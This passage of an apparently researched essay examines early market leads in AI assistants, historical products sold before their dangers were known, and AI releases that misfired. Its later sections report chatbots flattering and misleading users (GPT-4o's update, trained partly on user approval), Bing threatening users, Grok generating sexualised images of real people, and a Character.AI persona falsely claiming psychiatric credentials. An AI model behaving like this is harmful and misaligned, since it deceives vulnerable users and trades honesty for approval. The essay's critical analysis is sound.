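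ChatGPT's share of users fell from 89% to 79%, but the market grew so fast that its audience more than tripled. Cohen and colleagues found little sign that assistants took users from one another. The total number of users rose after each of 15 major launches, by an average of 13.7% within 30 days.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A fast-growing market will have grown a month after almost any date, and some of the launches were so close together that the same growth is counted twice. Cohen and colleagues accept that they cannot show causation. Rising totals also don't mean that nobody lost. If ChatGPT had kept 89% of a market of the same size, it would have had about 52 million more daily users.

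An episode in February 2026 suggests that many users can easily leave an AI assistant. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), millions moved towards Claude in the QuitGPT campaign, a protest against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Daniel McCarthy, one of Cohen's co-authors, says that OpenAI's active users stayed roughly flat while Anthropic's rose sharply, which he sees as another case of the whole market expanding. But ChatGPT had been growing, so a flat total could also mean that new users replaced those who left. Some of the protesters probably kept both apps.

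The consultancy Charles River Associates hosts the paper on its website. The paper's app figures come from Sensor Tower, which sells market data, and cover only phones. They leave out people who use an assistant mainly through a website, the use of Gemini within Google's search engine and office software, and nearly everything that businesses buy.

### Business customers

The order among business customers looks quite different. Claude's app was earning about $190,000 a day in December 2025, or about $70 million a year at that rate. Cohen and colleagues, citing an investment research firm, put Anthropic's total revenue for 2025 at about $9 billion, so the app brought in less than 1% of it. Anthropic had a very small presence among phone apps but had built a very large business elsewhere, much of it apparently by selling to other companies.

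Neither being first with consumers nor being first with the technology prevented that. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google looked like the clear leader in AI during the 2010s. Its researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Google rushed to sell products based on that work only after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

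Many organisations use more than one AI supplier. In May 2025 Asoni and colleagues surveyed 323 people, most of them in senior jobs. Of those who answered the question about models, 80% said their organisation used more than one, and 38% said it used four or more. Using several models was most common in technology companies (91%) and least common in manufacturing (69%). Among organisations that used only one model, more than half used ChatGPT.

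A customer that pays for three models can move work between them in an afternoon, so using several models makes a lead less secure. But the survey doesn't show how customers divide their work, and a company with four subscriptions may send nine tenths of its requests to one of them. The sample is also poor. The survey went to a Harvard institute's mailing list, whose members are probably keener on technology than most managers, and only 0.5% responded. Three of the four authors work for Charles River Associates and have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, in competition cases. Their clients benefit if regulators believe the market is open.

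PitchBook's note on Anthropic argued that business customers had built Claude Code too deeply into their systems to leave, but PitchBook sells research to investors, who would like Anthropic's lead to last. On OpenRouter, Chinese models had overtaken those of the three big American labs by October 2026, but that platform is designed to make switching easy. Neither source settles whether an early lead lasts, because some customers can switch easily while others, such as a software team that has spent a year building its testing around one agent, would find it harder.

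### Imitation against lock-in and data

More and more firms are competing to have the best model, and a lead typically lasts only a few months. The OECD counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best model available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, so it has an interest in finding a small gap, but even twice that gap would be much shorter than the 3.4-year lead that pioneers had in the 1970s and 1980s.

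A firm with a brief technical lead can keep its customers after losing it if they have reasons to stay. Cohen and colleagues expect an assistant's memory of its users to discourage switching. On a given day, 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly users open the app, compared with 19.5% of Claude's and 17% of Gemini's. ChatGPT's rate shows a strong habit, but people also return every day to a product they simply like, and would leave if they found a better one.

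Other kinds of lock-in help companies that already supply the customer's phone or office software. The OECD warns about assistants that are set as the default or bundled with other products. Google entered the assistant market late but can put Gemini in front of Android users at almost no cost. A startup that enters first lacks this advantage over later entrants, some of which may have it themselves.

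Asoni and colleagues doubt that user data will protect a leader as it protected Google's search engine. A click on a search result shows immediately which result was useful, while a long chatbot conversation is much harder to turn into an automatic improvement. They add that most AI products lack network effects because few connect users to each other, and that the cost of running the models prevents a leader from giving everything away. They wrote this in mid-2025 about tools for individuals, and they expect that products built on private data could behave differently. The claims agent, with its record of won and lost appeals, is one such product.

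RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates competition over AGI under a wide range of assumptions and finds two typical outcomes. In one, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead becomes overwhelming. This can happen even if AI does not improve itself, if use of the product supplies data for the next version or if profits pay for infrastructure that rivals cannot afford. Acting helps a follower much more while the gap is still small, so a firm that fears the second outcome has a reason to hurry.

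A simulation can show that both outcomes are possible, but not which one is happening. The rapid turnover among the best models fits the first outcome. Leading companies' spending on data centres could produce the second, but so far it has not stopped cheaper models from catching up.

The claims firm faces a more immediate threat of imitation. A competitor can rent the same model on launch day and copy the visible parts of the service within weeks, though not the firm's record of past appeals.

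## Products sold before their dangers were understood

Sales figures can measure a pioneer's commercial success, but not whether its product harmed buyers. Radium, shoe-fitting X-ray machines, leaded petrol and the sedative thalidomide were all new products that sold well and harmed some of the people who bought them.

| | Radium tonic and paint | Shoe-fitting X-ray machines | Leaded petrol | Thalidomide |
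|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | Paint by 1917, the tonic Radithor in 1918 | 1920s | February 1923 | October 1957 (West Germany) |
| Known at the time | Radium burns skin | X-rays cause burns and cancer | Lead is a cumulative poison | Overdoses rarely kill; effects in pregnancy untested |
| Who knew | Scientists, including the paint makers' chemists | Doctors and X-ray workers | The makers and the US Public Health Service | The maker knew what it had not tested |
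| Commercial motive | A health fad; fast, cheap dial painting | Drawing families into shops | More powerful engines and about 3 cents' profit a gallon | Replacing older sleeping pills |
| First clear warning | Sick dial painters, early 1920s | Medical journals, 1949 | Letters from scientists, 1922 | Nerve damage, 1959; birth defects, 1961 |
| End of sales | Radithor about 1931, radium paint decades later | US state bans from 1957; some machines in use until the 1970s | US by 1986, worldwide in July 2021 | November 1961 (West Germany) |
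| Harm | Dozens of known deaths | Burns; nobody counted the cancers | Lower intelligence in millions of children; early deaths | About 10,000 children born with severe defects |

### Radium and X-rays

William Bailey, a Harvard dropout who falsely called himself a doctor, sold 400,000 small bottles of Radithor, water containing radium, as a cure for common ailments between 1925 and 1930. Many rival products were harmless, though useless, because radium cost too much to include. Eben Byers, a rich industrialist and golf champion, drank about 1,400 bottles of Radithor and died of cancer of the jawbone in 1932. His death helped to end the fad for radium products. Someone who drank a few bottles and developed cancer years later would have had little reason to suspect Radithor.

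In Orange, New Jersey, women painted watch dials with glowing radium paint. Managers told them the paint was harmless and told them to shape their brushes with their lips, which was faster than rinsing and wasted less paint. When painters fell ill, the company hired Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist, to investigate. Drinker blamed the radium, but the company withheld his report and gave the state's labour department a version that cleared the factory.

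Some companies sold radium products despite the publicity. The French company Tho-Radia started selling radium cosmetics in 1932, the year Byers died, and kept radium in them until 1937.

The shoe-fitting X-ray machine had three portholes, through which the customer, a parent and the shop assistant could watch the customer's toe bones move inside a shoe. Doctors had known since about 1900 that X-rays could injure people, but the machine's makers and the shops seem to have assumed that a few seconds' exposure was too little to matter. That may have been nearly true for most customers. Assistants who used the machine all day ran a larger risk, but nobody recorded how much radiation they or the children received, so the total harm is unknown.

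### Leaded petrol

General Motors was behind Ford in sales and wanted a more powerful engine, but such engines "knocked" when the petrol ignited too soon. In December 1921 the company's researchers, led by the chemist Thomas Midgley, found that a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock in a gallon of petrol. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Midgley expected to capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn $36 million a year.

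Scientists warned GM about leaded petrol before it sold any. In 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General then asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered public health. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes Midgley's reply that GM had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in February 1923.

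That year Irénée du Pont, head of the chemical company DuPont, which was to make the additive, told its technical director in a letter to treat the work like a war order. He cited the contract's deadline and said that every day saved was a day's advantage over "possible competition". The letter is the best evidence in any of the four cases that fear of a rival made a firm hurry.

Factory workers were the first people harmed. Standard Oil opened a plant in New Jersey in 1924, although visiting DuPont engineers thought its precautions "grossly inadequate". Within about two months, five of its workers had hallucinated and died, and some 35 others were seriously ill. Needleman and Gee count at least 11 deaths across the three companies' sites, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

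GM had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The contract let the Ethyl Corporation, the three companies' joint venture, approve drafts before publication. The bureau announced reassuring results within days of the deaths. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. It was supposed to last several days and consider other additives, but it ended in under seven hours without discussing them. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid Ethyl consultant, argued that 27 months of public sales would have revealed any poisoning. That was probably long enough to reveal a fast poison, but a slow one could have gone unnoticed. *Dynamic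 Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from that April, before the conference, in which Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of experts studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers over seven months. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use or longer exposure might prove this conclusion wrong and asked for publicly funded research to continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. For the next 40 years, according to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and GM conducted and paid for all studies of the additive.

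The companies also told the public that nothing else would work. Kovarik shows that they knew this was false, since Midgley had praised blends of petrol and alcohol to other engineers in 1921 and several firms were selling alternatives. Whether alcohol could have competed on price is less clear. The alcohol in an effective blend, which was 10% to 20% of the fuel, would have cost between one and four cents per gallon of fuel at the price Ford quoted to a committee member, before subtracting the cost of the petrol it replaced. At the $2 a gallon that Midgley estimated for alcohol from farm waste, it would have cost 20 to 40 cents.

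Competition may have brought leaded petrol to market sooner, but Ethyl's market power helped keep it there. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained Ethyl's additive, and the company refused to supply wholesalers who cut prices. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling the fuel dangerous.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. He then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Change came when GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, had less to lose. In 1970 it announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The government ordered a phase-down of lead in petrol in 1973 and defeated the industry's lawsuits. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol halved, and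 the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

During those years nearly 80% of American children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. US health authorities now recommend action at 3.5 micrograms. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, an average of about 2.6 each. Filling stations in Algeria were the last to sell leaded petrol, and they stopped in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, but UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, led the campaign against leaded petrol and had reason to stress the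 benefits.

Needleman was a party to the dispute too. His research in the 1970s linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence, and the industry attacked him for it. The letters and contracts from the 1920s don't depend on his judgement, but his story about a dinner with a DuPont employee does. He says the employee told him, over a good deal of wine, that the company would not spend $100 million on developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off.

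### Thalidomide in two countries

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal started selling thalidomide in October 1957, without prescription, as an unusually safe sedative. An overdose was less likely to be fatal than an overdose of the older sleeping pills. But the company had not tested the drug on pregnant animals. By early 1961 it had received hundreds of reports of nerve damage, but it kept selling the drug. That November the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it within two weeks. Several thousand of the affected children were born in West Germany.

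The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. At the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined as a reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly, despite pressure from the company, which had hoped to be selling the drug by Christmas. When she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage, she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had none, and it withdrew its application after reports from Germany linked the drug to birth defects.

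This is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstance exposes some people to a cause and spares others. The drug and the years were the same, but the United States, with about three times West Germany's population, had only 17 confirmed cases in the agency's count. If the drug had sold as widely there as in West Germany, it could have injured more than 10,000 American children.

Kelsey required thalidomide's seller to produce evidence that the drug was safe, and the seller couldn't, though she did not foresee the birth defects. But at the 1925 lead conference, industry succeeded in making its critics prove that leaded gasoline was dangerous. Kelsey's approach also delays good drugs, and Philipson and colleagues tried to estimate how much this harms patients, so we can't tell from thalidomide alone how strict a reviewer should be.

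While waiting for American approval of thalidomide, Richardson-Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors in what it called a trial. Many of the doctors kept no record of which patients took them. A staged release run this way exposes people to a product's risks but teaches the firm little about them.

### What the cases have in common

All four sellers started before anyone had measured the most important effects. How long they continued depended largely on how easily doctors could trace the harm. Thalidomide's injuries were rare and obvious at birth, just months after the mother took the pill, so sales lasted only four years. Lead lowered almost everybody's IQ by a few points, which was nearly impossible to detect without an unexposed group for comparison. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, compared exposed workers with others in the same factory, found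 lead in both groups and concluded that lead was natural and mostly harmless. When critics objected to the comparison, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well, partly because they too were contaminated.

Sellers also controlled much of the evidence about lead, radium paint and, for a while, thalidomide. Manufacturers of shoe-fitting X-ray machines could not have hidden the danger, because hospitals knew about X-ray injuries, but regulators were slow to act. In each case somebody had an income to protect, though a shop could give up its X-ray machine far more easily than the oil industry could change its fuel.

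Rivalry is a less consistent factor in these cases. It helps explain why leaded petrol was launched, but not why a dominant supplier kept selling it for decades. Shoe shops probably copied one another because a shop without the machine looked old-fashioned, which resembles fear of missing out. The dial painters' employers wanted to save time and paint. Bailey sold Radithor during a fad with many competing products, but there is no sign that a competitor forced him to release it early. Grünenthal wanted to win customers from the makers of older sedatives, but it was not racing another firm to sell thalidomide. Of the four cases, only leaded petrol looks much like the race in Choi and colleagues' model, and even a firm with no rivals might have released it, expecting large profits and little liability.

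### How often the alarm is false

If we study only disasters, hasty sales will always seem to end badly. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 histories of hazards on which governments acted late. Its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, says the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came. This is a good way to study slow responses, but it cannot show how many credible warnings turn out to be wrong. The editors had invited industry to send examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. The agency's second volume, published in 2013, included a review of false alarms to fill the gap.

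For that review, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, gathered 88 cases that other writers had called needless regulation. They used a definition that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had set out in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later science must show with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there. Their full list sorts the cases as follows:

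| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the table supports only the narrower claim that critics of regulation had chosen many bad examples. If later research cleared all 32 unsettled cases, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28.

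The definition also leaves out harmful mistakes. A commentary on the website of Cambridge Network, a British business association, objects that a scare doesn't count unless a regulator acted on it. Hansen and Tickner therefore exclude the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, although it lowered British vaccination rates. They also exclude Bendectin, a morning sickness pill made by the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in America. Lawsuits over birth defects drove it off the US market in 1983. Large studies found no such effect, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Because of a false alarm, pregnant women in the US went 30 years without an approved treatment that worked.

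The exclusions also have the opposite effect. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women in the 1970s, is listed as an alarm without regulation, so that category includes real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

Only two of the four accepted false alarms involved holding back a safe product. One was over saccharin, a sweetener that the US government required to carry a warning label in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism apparently doesn't apply to people, and the government dropped the label. The mistake did fairly little harm, since saccharin stayed on sale and the warning encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. The other was over food irradiation, which kills bacteria. The FDA approved no new uses for most of two decades, and by one official estimate, treating just a tenth of American poultry could save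 up to $50 million a year.

When the US government feared corn blight, it encouraged farmers to plant extra corn. Its response to swine flu in 1976 was hasty. Fearing an epidemic, it set out to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over a rare nerve disease, which struck roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came. Preparing the vaccine early was sensible given what scientists knew then, but storing it would have let officials decide later whether to use it.

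### What a fair sample would need

A study of only harmful products cannot show how reliable early warnings are, because it leaves out warnings about products that proved harmless. Suppose firms launch 1,000 products and 20 of them do serious harm. Scientists warn about 15 of those 20, and also about one in ten of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studied only the 20 harmful products would find early warnings for three quarters of them and might conclude that regulators should always act on warnings. Regulators who stopped every product with a warning would have stopped 113, of which 98 were harmless. If scientists had warned about only one in a hundred of the harmless products, 15 of about 25 warnings would have been right.

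A fair sample would start with every product of one type from a given period, such as all the new drugs submitted to the FDA in 1960, including those that firms delayed or abandoned. Researchers would record the warnings and the state of competition at launch before looking at what happened later. They would follow harmless and harmful products for the same length of time, and count what people lost when a useful product came late. For slow harms like lead's, the follow-up would take decades. Golder and Tellis made a similar correction in their study of market pioneers by searching old magazines for firms that had disappeared.

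## AI products that were released and then failed

The damage done by releasing AI products too early has depended on how soon somebody noticed the fault and whether the company then wanted to fix it. An AI company can change a product for hundreds of millions of people in a day, so an early release should do less damage than it did with thalidomide, which stayed on sale for four years, or leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades.

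### Bing and Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT was released. The next day Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters that a race was starting. Noam Shazeer, a former Google engineer, said Google had hesitated for years to release a chatbot because it feared the consequences if one said something wrong (Business Insider, 2023).

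Microsoft let people use its Bing chatbot from a waiting list, which more than a million joined within two days. In long conversations Bing made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Microsoft seems not to have expected this, although a user of an earlier test version had complained the previous November that the chatbot was rude. Ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, then relaxed the limit over the following weeks. The episode embarrassed the company but did little lasting harm.

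Bard failed in a Google advertisement before the public could use it. It credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Astronomers quickly spotted the mistake, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were probably also reacting to Microsoft's launch, since one wrong fact is easy to correct.

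### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best documented of these failures, because the company published its own account and reporters later interviewed its staff. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

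No rival's launch date seems to have forced this release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe steadier pressure to justify the company's valuation to investors. By April 2025, OpenAI was judging ChatGPT partly by how many people came back each day or week. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, remembers that when the company began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues didn't see why it mattered.

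OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked useful alone, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

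OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users, though the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It then ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

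None of these pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had written a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, whoever approved HH overruled a warning about the fault that later embarrassed the company.

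OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back HH, a model version with good test scores, because a few expert testers had doubts. It released HH because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automatic tests and trial results overrule the expert testers.

The trial results also deserved less weight than they got. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested it by measuring their approval, so flattery would help a model pass the test. A larger trial would have had the same problem. It would also have measured what users liked at the time, while the harm from flattery, such as a bad investment or a growing delusion, could take weeks to appear.

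OpenAI finished rolling out HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April, and users complained about its flattery within hours. One mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

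The restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, as Sam Altman acknowledged. Restoring an even earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Since March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The company was checking users' conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

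Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are weak evidence about HH in particular. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide, died two weeks before HH was released. The cases also don't establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

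After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its checks, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and committed to announcing small updates as well as large ones. GPT-5 flattered users less, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental illness.

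But some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. One goal in a linked memo was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use had counted in HH's favour, and it was still a target six months after OpenAI withdrew HH.

### Grok's image editing

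Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users alter any picture posted there by typing an instruction to Grok. People used it to make sexualised pictures of women and some children from ordinary photographs of them.

The evidence of competitive pressure is weaker here. xAI had entered the market late and competed partly by promoting Grok as less restricted than its rivals, but that doesn't show that it rushed out the editing button to beat a competitor. It did have reason to expect trouble. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and in August 2025 a reporter at The Verge had found that xAI's new video generator would produce topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

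The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok had made about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X had sued the group in 2023, so the group is hardly neutral, but even if its estimate were ten times too high, Grok would still have made about 300,000 such pictures.

On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers, and five days later it said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Reporters kept finding ways around the block. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily suspended access to Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. By then people had copied many of the pictures to places X does not control.

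### Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, was nearly the first to enter a new market. Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it after working at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot that the company had declined to release. Shazeer said in an interview, Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), that large companies had too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. He said in No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023) that the plan was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT.

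Shazeer told Wang that an AI doctor would be slow to launch because it would have to be very careful about false information. He thought an AI friend could launch quickly because it was entertainment, and making things up was a feature. He wanted to push ahead instead of waiting five years until "we solve all the problems".

Users didn't keep to the distinction between friends and doctors. In the No Priors interview, Shazeer mentioned lonely and troubled people on Character.ai, and users who had made a video-game character their therapist. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued the company three years later because a character had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a fake licence number. People in the industry also knew about the danger of emotional dependence. In 2020 OpenAI's staff had seen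 users of Replika, a companion app built on its technology, fall in love with their chatbots, and the two companies eventually stopped working together.

In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the state's Attorney General alleges that the founders knew the product wasn't ready, because they hadn't finished the safety work they had endorsed in a research paper seven months before the launch. The complaint is one side's argument, and even its dates need checking. It also alleges that the founders left Google and started the company after June 2022, when another engineer's claim that LaMDA was sentient had caused alarm. That cannot be right, because the same complaint dates the company's founding to 2021, and Shazeer, one of the founders, says he had left Google before the episode.

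Kentucky says Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users. In April 2023, users who sent a message on a given day spent about two hours on the site. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after forming sexual relationships with its chatbots. His family sued that October, and eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that the company announced changes the same day to block sexual conversations with minors. The company waited another year before announcing that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. Fortune (2025) reported that this change would take effect by 25 November 2025. Kentucky alleges that children can still get in by entering a false date of birth.

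Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In December it agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million with other benefits, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a technology licence, and a judge has yet to approve either deal. The company was once worth more than $1 billion, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Character.AI blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, but did not separate the cost of the lawsuits from the cost of running its models.

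In August 2024, two months before Setzer's family sued, Google rehired Character.AI's founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). That is more than 80 times what the app and business sold for in 2026. A fast launch may therefore have been very profitable for the people who chose it, although Kentucky is suing both founders personally. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm bears the cost of releasing an unsafe product in the same period, whereas Character.AI's costs came years later, mostly under new management.

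### Lawsuits over released chatbots

In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let a suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, its founders and Google. She allowed claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Her order did not decide whether the claims were true. Early in 2026 the companies agreed to settle several families' suits, so no jury weighed the evidence in them.

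OpenAI faces far more claims. On 13 and 14 October 2026, eight states and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against it. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare these complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety while selling harmful products, and moved from one release to the next with too little testing. They treat sycophancy as a way of keeping people engaged. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

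Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the flattering update. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Raine's parents allege Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google, making proper safety testing impossible. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes an employee who recalled that staff had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

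OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing fits the allegation, but companies also choose such dates for publicity. It is also unclear whether a few more months of OpenAI's existing tests would have caught a fault that develops over weeks of conversation with one person.

OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and attributes any harm to misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Some other claims will be hard to prove. James Gates, for example, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the case against her for lack of evidence.

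OpenAI sometimes responds that a case involves an older version. It said this about Bowen Wan, whose parents allege that GPT-4o advised her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after she died. The version was therefore still available when she died.

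### The argument for iterative deployment

These cases partly support a good argument for releasing early, which is that real use reveals problems that testing misses. Tests cover the faults that their designers thought of. After the April update, OpenAI wrote that it can test extensively for dangers it knows about but that real use helps it find subtler ones. For example, it had learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. No test before GPT-4o's launch could have revealed a habit that users hadn't yet formed. Similarly, Microsoft had not planned for people who wanted to chat with a search engine for hours.

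OpenAI has maintained since 2023 that releasing gradually stronger models also gives people and governments outside the company time to adapt, whereas years of secret development would confront them with all the changes at once. Bing, for example, came out while the models were still weak and few people relied on them, and it showed a large audience that a fluent chatbot could behave very strangely.

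A company learns from use only if it monitors that use, which Gans's model assumes it does. OpenAI wasn't searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress, so it relied on emails to its executives to find out about users' delusions, even though ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

The companies could also have learned some of these lessons before release. OpenAI released HH without a sycophancy test, although Anthropic's was already three years old. xAI could have predicted what people would do with an image-editing tool that had few limits before they made millions of pictures with it. Iterative deployment justifies exposing users only to faults that a firm could not have found beforehand, which excludes some of the faults it never looked for.

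How well real use corrects a fault depends largely on who experiences it:

| Fault | Who could report it | Time to the main correction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's threats | The user, at once | 10 days | Little |
| HH's flattery | The user, at once | About 5 days | A milder form in the restored version |
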